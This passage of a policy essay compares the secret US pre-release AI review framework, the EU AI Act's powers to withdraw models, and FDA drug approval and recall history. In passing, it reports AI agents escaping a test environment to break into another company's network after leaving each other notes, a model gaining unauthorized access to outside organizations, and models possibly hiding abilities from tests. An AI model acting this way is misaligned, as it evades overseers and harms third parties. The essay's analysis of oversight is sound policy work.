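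Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit a model close to launch, and officials from several agencies will share the review. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, though officials told industry that they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The exemption leaves out models that a government can't recall, including the Chinese ones that most worry U.S. officials.

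The review would reportedly cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Most proposals ignore internal use, which caused a serious incident in July. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would come too late to prevent an incident like that.

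Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of several critics of the secrecy, called it "baffling," as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published hacking benchmark. But that doesn't explain why the definitions, the deadlines and the names of the deciding officials are secret too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect.

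On August 3, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent nine questions to the White House and three cabinet secretaries. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks what standards the administration uses, who makes the decisions, and how a company can see the case against its model, submit evidence and appeal. The seventh question asks what legal authority officials rely on when they informally tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

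They also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models, but their evidence is thin. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, which reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. They also noted that the company hacked by OpenAI's models had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American ones refused to help. That is a drawback of strict safeguards, and it could have happened without any government review. However, as the senators suggest, government pressure could make developers set their filters even more strictly.

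### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, signed a second voluntary arrangement. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls are effective. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports.

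The August framework covers individual models, while the accord mainly covers how companies run themselves. An auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures without judging whether its next model is safe to release. The reports go to the company's board, whose members have a duty to shareholders, and the published steps don't include a penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also planned a board of about 10 people to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

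The accord allows for these steps to become law later. Amodei said at the meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion."

### The autumn releases

Anthropic's release of its next models shows some influence from the new arrangements. The company released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and again limited the Mythos version to approved partners. The technology site tbreak reports that the partners were all American organizations at first, and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. This coordination resembles the joint selection of trusted partners in the June order.

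Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did give access to similar American organizations. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, said an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth."

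The British case is a useful comparison because the institute has no export order to back its requests. Anthropic declined to submit the model there but gave access to testers in the US, where the government had recently shut down two of the company's models. The comparison is imperfect because, after June, Anthropic may have been wary of giving any foreign body, even a friendly one, access to a Mythos model.

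The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. It is unclear whether the US government reviewed that model or Google's Gemini 4 models, and if so on what terms. Google had given the US government early access to a smaller cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. By November, access to Mythos seemed to be widening. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply through the company's own verification programs.

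### Whether "voluntary" review is licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. It argues that the administration now sets the standard for a powerful model and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. It also argues that the June order against Anthropic serves as an "implicit threat" to any company that refuses. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private.

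The White House rejects this description. An official told Axios, speaking about GPT-5.6, that "no such permission is required or granted," that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and that any tests or meetings are voluntary.

This is correct as a description of the executive order. OpenAI didn't need a permit under it, and no official is on record threatening the company. OpenAI had also started cooperating before the government moved against Anthropic, so fear of an export order can't explain all of its behavior. It had other reasons to cooperate, including the risk of blame if criminals used a model that the government had asked it to hold back.

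But the official's account is incomplete. OpenAI changed its launch plan because the government asked, two weeks after another company had lost its best models in an afternoon. According to a source's paraphrase, Lutnick wanted to know that the government had "approved" the model. In June an official had also said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. These facts suggest that refusing would have been a large and unpredictable risk for OpenAI, though nobody knows how large because OpenAI didn't refuse.

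The review of GPT-5.6 therefore worked much like a license while it lasted, but it gave the government more freedom than an ordinary license would. License applicants usually know the standard and can appeal a rejection, but OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no way to appeal. The government also had a say in which customers got access first, whereas drug regulators don't usually choose which hospitals get a new medicine. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that politics affected the GPT-5.6 list, but the secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect.

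The arrangement is also weaker than a license, because a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. The government would then have to find some other power to stop the release, as it did in June, and defend using that power if the company sued.

### The case for a voluntary route

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare a month before the order, argued that voluntary testing could work. Dean Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. They worried that AI companies learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the hospitals, small businesses and local governments that may have to defend against it. Britain's institute had found that an earlier Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a person about 20 hours.

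Under the plan, companies would give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organizations find and fix weaknesses. To use the fund, CISA's director would have to judge that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Companies would agree to the tests because they already shared models with CAISI, and because none wanted press reports that it had skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

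Ball and Frazier also doubted that the president could make testing compulsory. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that President Biden had relied on in a 2023 executive order to require AI testing. They thought it let the government collect information about industry but not demand a model. They quickly dismissed two other laws, on economic emergencies and communications. They didn't discuss export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later, and a company's participation looks less voluntary once the government has found a way to compel it.

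The GPT-5.6 review fits part of Ball and Frazier's plan well. CAISI did the testing, the preview lasted just under two weeks, and OpenAI cooperated without a statute requiring it to. If the extra tests were useful, the short delay was reasonable for a model with this much hacking ability. But Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to base its findings on "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations," and the government chose a classified benchmark instead. They also intended the waiting period to help defenders prepare, whereas OpenAI's preview gave about 20 companies a head start. By late June, Ball was saying that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules."

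### What review does to smaller companies

Another objection is that any vetting favors companies that are already large. In the GPT-5.6 review, for example, OpenAI could keep experts in Washington for as long as officials had questions and afford a huge automated search for jailbreaks. It could also survive a delay in selling its main product, while a startup with one model and a few months of cash might not.

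A review limited to state-of-the-art models would mostly burden the leading companies. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales of GPT-5.6, while its smaller rivals lost nothing. The exemption for open-weight models also favors companies trying to catch up, since they often publish their weights. The GPT-5.6 record therefore gives little support to the claim that vetting always hurts entrants, although vetting might hurt them if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models caught up with it.

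The secrecy is harder to defend on these grounds. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July. A White House official said many more companies were involved, and Forlini reports that some smaller ones attended the August briefing. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out, and that groups on the left and right wanted the document published. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they hadn't seen.

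The exemption for open models could hurt their developers. Some of these developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A hospital choosing between two models may well take "reviewed by the US government" as a sign of safety, though it can't find out what the reviewers tested.

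## The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a published legal basis for what the United States improvised in June. Under the Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can have a general-purpose AI model restricted or taken off the European market. Makers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office, part of the Commission, does most of this work.

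### Which models count, and why they need no license

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do harm on a European scale. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 10,000 AI chips would reach that number in about 29 days. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

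A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may arrive while the model is still training. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The developer can then release the model on its own judgment, without waiting for the Commission's approval. This avoids the delays of an approval system, but the Commission may not examine a dangerous model until Europeans are already using it.

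The rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### From a warning to an evaluation

Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, though national authorities can ask it to act. Article 89 has the AI Office monitor developers and lets businesses that build products on someone else's model file complaints. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

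The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects, can also issue a warning. Under Article 90 of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the requirement as a simple majority, so at least half the members, plus one, would normally have to agree. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to.

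The Commission usually begins by asking for documents. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

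*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedures, allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable right.

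The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share ownership or management with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation. The Commission can also ask for mitigation, such as a better filter, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Finally, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme case.

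The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat the condition about an evaluation, so the Commission need only find the measure "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but the text sets no threshold.

A settlement is more likely than a withdrawal. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests anything. If the developer offers to fix the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic, for example, could have offered its new classifier for Fable 5 as such a fix.

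The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request made under Article 93. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules on models, giving misleading information, or refusing access to a model.

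The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so a withdrawal depends on the developer's cooperation. A rich developer could in theory pay a fine and keep selling the model, though it would risk further fines. It is also unclear what a "recall" of a model would involve, because the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. For a hosted model, the developer would presumably block European users, while downloaded copies of open weights would stay out of reach.

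### The emergency route

The July regulation added a faster option, which is the closest the EU has come to a shutdown order. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act, which means the evidence must point to a violation at first sight but doesn't have to prove it yet.

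A developer could challenge this power in court because Articles 90 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, so the developer could argue that it used a procedural rule to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only allows it to act sooner. This reply is weaker if the developer refuses to comply and the Commission treats the interim order as binding in itself, since Article 93 provides only for requests.

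### The developer's rights

A developer that faces a fine has fairly detailed rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer gets the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

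The rights a developer has before a fine don't automatically apply when the Commission asks it to withdraw a model. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, borrows the protections of a 2019 EU law on product safety checks. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. A developer therefore has clearer rights before a fine than before losing its European market, which could cost it more.

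The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. For fines, the court has "unlimited jurisdiction," so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For a withdrawal, it can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully, and EU judges tend to defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical questions. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. Requesting a suspension matters a great deal for AI because EU cases often take years and a frontier model may be out of date within months.

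Still, this is much more than Anthropic had in June. The EU's emergency procedure could also be fast and one-sided, but the Commission would have to identify a rule that the developer seemed to have broken.

### The division between Brussels and the national authorities

The Commission enforces the Act's rules for models, while national authorities oversee most of the products built with them. The Act classifies some of these products as "high-risk," such as software that ranks job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that a "notifying authority" in each country designates independent bodies to assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. After that, a "market surveillance authority" can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Many developers will be allowed to do the first assessment themselves, but they will have to do it before selling the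 product. In this respect, the Act is closer to requiring pre-market approval for a hiring tool than for the frontier model behind it.

National enforcement has started slowly. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27 countries. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

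The Omnibus also moved more supervision to the AI Office, which now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists them:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that made the model, such as a chatbot from a frontier developer
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine

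The original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising the first group, but its role in supervising the second is new. There are several exceptions, including AI in products such as medical devices, and AI used by police, courts, border authorities and banks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that national authorities still supervise these systems. The Omnibus made no marked changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, so the power to withdraw a model is the one the EU adopted in 2024.

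### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

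The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident over the summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more boldly.

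In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on loss of control on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

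The Act may limit the investigation because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Constantin's outlet or its sources that this exclusion covers the companies' tests. The AI Office could cite Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That argument is strongest for a model already on sale and is harder to apply to the OpenAI incident, which arose from tests of an unreleased model.

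The answer will also affect how early the Commission can step in. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, a developer could refuse evaluation until launch day, and the EU would have little control over what the developer does with the model internally.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any developer, ordered a withdrawal or imposed a fine under these powers. It has used only the less severe measures available to it.

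### One enforcer or twenty-seven

The best argument for a single enforcer is that few people know how to evaluate a frontier model. Even the AI Office has trouble finding enough of them. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. If 27 countries each had to build such a team, most would probably have a handful of people or none, as the slow start on high-risk systems suggests.

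Having one enforcer also suits the EU's single market. If France withdrew a hosted model and Belgium did not, French users could still reach it through a Belgian business, and the developer would face two sets of demands. In *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, the law firm Freshfields expects model makers to have more certainty about fines than companies under the national regimes. A large regulator can also insist on access. Stan reports that the Commission had spent months asking for access to Mythos when it still depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

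The argument against this power is that the Commission does almost everything itself. It wrote the procedural rules, and it decides which models carry systemic risk, chooses the experts, investigates, and decides whether the developer broke the law. An official who has spent a year building a case may find it hard to conclude that the case has no merit. Critics of an American licensing agency worry about much the same concentration of authority.

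The Commission has enforced EU competition law in a similar way for decades, with the courts as a check, and a committee of member states gave its opinion on the July regulation before the Commission adopted it. These constraints are weakest in an emergency, when the Commission can keep a model off the market before anyone outside the Commission has tested its evidence. Having a separate official or panel confirm an interim order within a few days would help, without requiring 27 regulators.

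Trade pressure, by contrast, could make the Commission too lenient. Most of the leading models are American, and the Commission also negotiates tariffs for the EU. Stan notes that Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. Officials considering whether to withdraw an American model would know that the US might respond with tariffs on European cars or farm products. An independent agency might resist this pressure better, although EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can give one. National authorities would be no better at resisting it, since a small country has less bargaining power than the whole EU.

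The Commission did fine Google, so it doesn't always back down. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had backed down over a model. Article 90 requires the AI Office to inform the member states' Board when it takes a measure, but not to explain why it took none after the panel raised an alert.

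## Drug approval and withdrawal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, whereas a company can put a frontier model on the European market without anyone's approval. People who want governments to require approval for AI models often cite the FDA as an example. Kevin Hassett, a top White House economic adviser, said in May 2026 that developers should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Decades of research on the FDA provide evidence on how often it approves bad drugs and how much harm its caution causes.

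### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new compound on animals. It then applies to the FDA for "investigational new drug" status and may begin testing on people if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. Phase I trials usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

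The company then submits all its results, along with data on how it makes the drug. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians check this evidence and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular disease. If they approve the drug, they also settle the wording of the label.

The trials and the approval decision reinforce each other. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA usually wants more evidence than a company would, so companies run more trials. These trials account for more of the cost than the review does. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the agency's trust.

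Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no cases. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, and it can require new warnings or more studies. But companies have less reason to hurry once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite research that found that, by 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008.

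### Why most drug recalls are voluntary

A drug recall usually covers particular batches, such as those that are contaminated or mislabeled. The company tells its customers and takes the stock back. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) states that the agency "does not have authority to mandate a recall of a human drug." If a company refuses to act, the FDA can go to court to seize the drug or stop its sale. Most companies would rather recall a drug than face this, so "voluntary" recalls often happen under considerable pressure.

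Congress has since made one exception. In 2018, responding to the opioid crisis, it let the FDA order recalls of controlled substances, a power it had not granted after a crisis over the blood thinner heparin a decade earlier, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. The FDA still cannot order recalls of most drugs, but the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced in March, would extend the power to all of them. The agency can already order recalls of food, medical devices, tobacco and cosmetics, according to Mettler's *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*.

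The voluntary system works worst with companies that have little to lose. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, told Congress about contaminated eye drops from India that had damaged patients' sight. According to Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress*, she said the agency could not make the manufacturer recall them promptly, and patients continued to be harmed in the meantime. A government that relies on AI developers' cooperation could have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI need good relations with Washington, but an obscure company hosting a dangerous model might not care about those relations.

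Recalling a batch leaves the drug's approval in place. To end the approval, the FDA normally has to offer the company a hearing, which can take many months.

### The phenformin suspension

If the US health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health," the secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately and give the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary can't delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

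A health secretary first used this power in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, and this is apparently its only use against a human drug. Phenformin caused lactic acid to build up in some patients' blood, which killed about half of them. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended withdrawing the drug. A consumer group asked the secretary to suspend it the following April, and the FDA began the ordinary withdrawal process and held a public hearing in May. Secretary Joseph Califano suspended the approval on July 25.

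The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. Its other figures imply that roughly 370,000 people were taking the drug. The ordinary withdrawal process would have taken another 6 to 12 months, and as many as 700 people might have died in that time. Califano instead gave companies 90 days to end general sales, so that most patients could switch to another treatment, and kept the drug available to a few who had no good alternative.

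Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that evidence the government had held for months could not show an imminent hazard. Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, refused to block the suspension. The judge accepted five criteria that Califano had used:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary process ran
- how likely that harm was
- what sudden removal would do to current patients
- whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal anyway
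- whether something milder would protect the public

The judge decided that a hazard was "imminent" if serious harm was likely before the ordinary process finished, even without a sudden crisis.

Califano's order had much more public evidence behind it than the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, but it took far longer. General sales ended a year after the committee's recommendation, and at the FDA's estimated rates, about 50 to 700 people could have died in that year. An AI emergency might require action in less than a week, but officials can still work through a list like Califano's quickly, including whether a milder measure would be enough.

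### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

Congress created the emergency power in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Companies in many countries sold thalidomide as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. But its American distributor had already given it to more than a thousand doctors for supposed trials, and some of their patients had babies with these defects.

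The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA more control over trials. Previously, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Under the amendments, a company had to wait for approval. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of these changes in a 1973 paper. The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 42 in 1951–1962 to about 16 in 1963–1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs from the demand for medicines. The model predicted that the old rate would continue, so he attributed almost the whole decline to the amendments. He also found little sign that the amendments had reduced the share of ineffective drugs. He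 estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling for about three years before the law passed. Counting drugs also treats a minor variation on an existing pill as equal to a new antibiotic, so the loss to health may have been proportionally smaller than the drop in new drugs.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules, to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the two countries were otherwise similar, the stricter American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline. This is a large cost,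 but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

### Vioxx and the deadline effect

Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, is an example of the opposite error. In 2000 a large trial found that patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the FDA didn't add the results to the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial in which 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Much of this harm might have been avoided after approval, since the first trial had found the higher rate of heart attacks four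 years before the withdrawal.

*News Briefs*, in a clinicians' newsletter, reports that the FDA approved Vioxx at its review deadline. Such deadlines date from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees and the agency promises faster decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

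Daniel Carpenter (who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*), Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker studied the deadlines in 2008, using approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. They found that the deadlines had led the FDA to approve many more drugs in the last weeks before time ran out. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8 times.

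The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter issued a correction but stood by the conclusion. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs that the agency had approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety flag, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is only about 13 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

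A later exchange did not settle the matter. Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. One such explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so drugs with doubtful safety records would tend to reach the deadline even if reviewers never rushed.

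The evidence that deadlines make drugs more dangerous is suggestive but inconclusive. There is clearer evidence that they change when officials decide. A short deadline for AI testing, like the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, could have a similar effect. One solution would be to let testers extend the period when they can name a specific unresolved danger.

### What a failed test means

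Even a good test can block many more safe products than dangerous ones if dangerous products are rare. In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 1,000 AI models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models, so it flags 18 and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 safe models, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 15.5%, are dangerous.

If the regulator blocks every flagged model, it blocks more than five safe models for each dangerous one. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 5.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems very likely for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but less so for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails. Blocking is also easier to justify for open weights than for a hosted model, because the regulator can't recall weights once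 they have been released.

The regulator could instead hold the 116 models and test them again. If the second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 16 of the dangerous models and 10 of the safe ones. A model that fails both tests then has about a 62% chance of being dangerous, but about four dangerous models get through instead of two. The two tests might not be independent, however, because a model that hides an ability in one may also hide it in the other.

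These results depend heavily on how many models are dangerous to begin with. The table keeps the same test and changes only that share.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous models flagged per 1,000 tested | Safe models flagged per 1,000 tested | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69.2% |

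The FDA can estimate shares like this from decades of past drugs. An AI regulator would have far fewer models to learn from, and the dangers would change as models improved. It might know how often its test detects a danger deliberately planted in a model, yet have little idea how likely a new model that fails the test is to be dangerous.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The White House soon dropped Hassett's idea, but others have revived it. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval process in October. In December, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys powerful AI systems and ban the most dangerous ones.

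*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the most detailed attempt to apply the FDA's methods to AI. The institute argues that regulators should examine general-purpose models throughout their development and use, and that developers should have to prove their models safe. Carpenter and Ezell are more skeptical, though they don't rule out that approval could work later.

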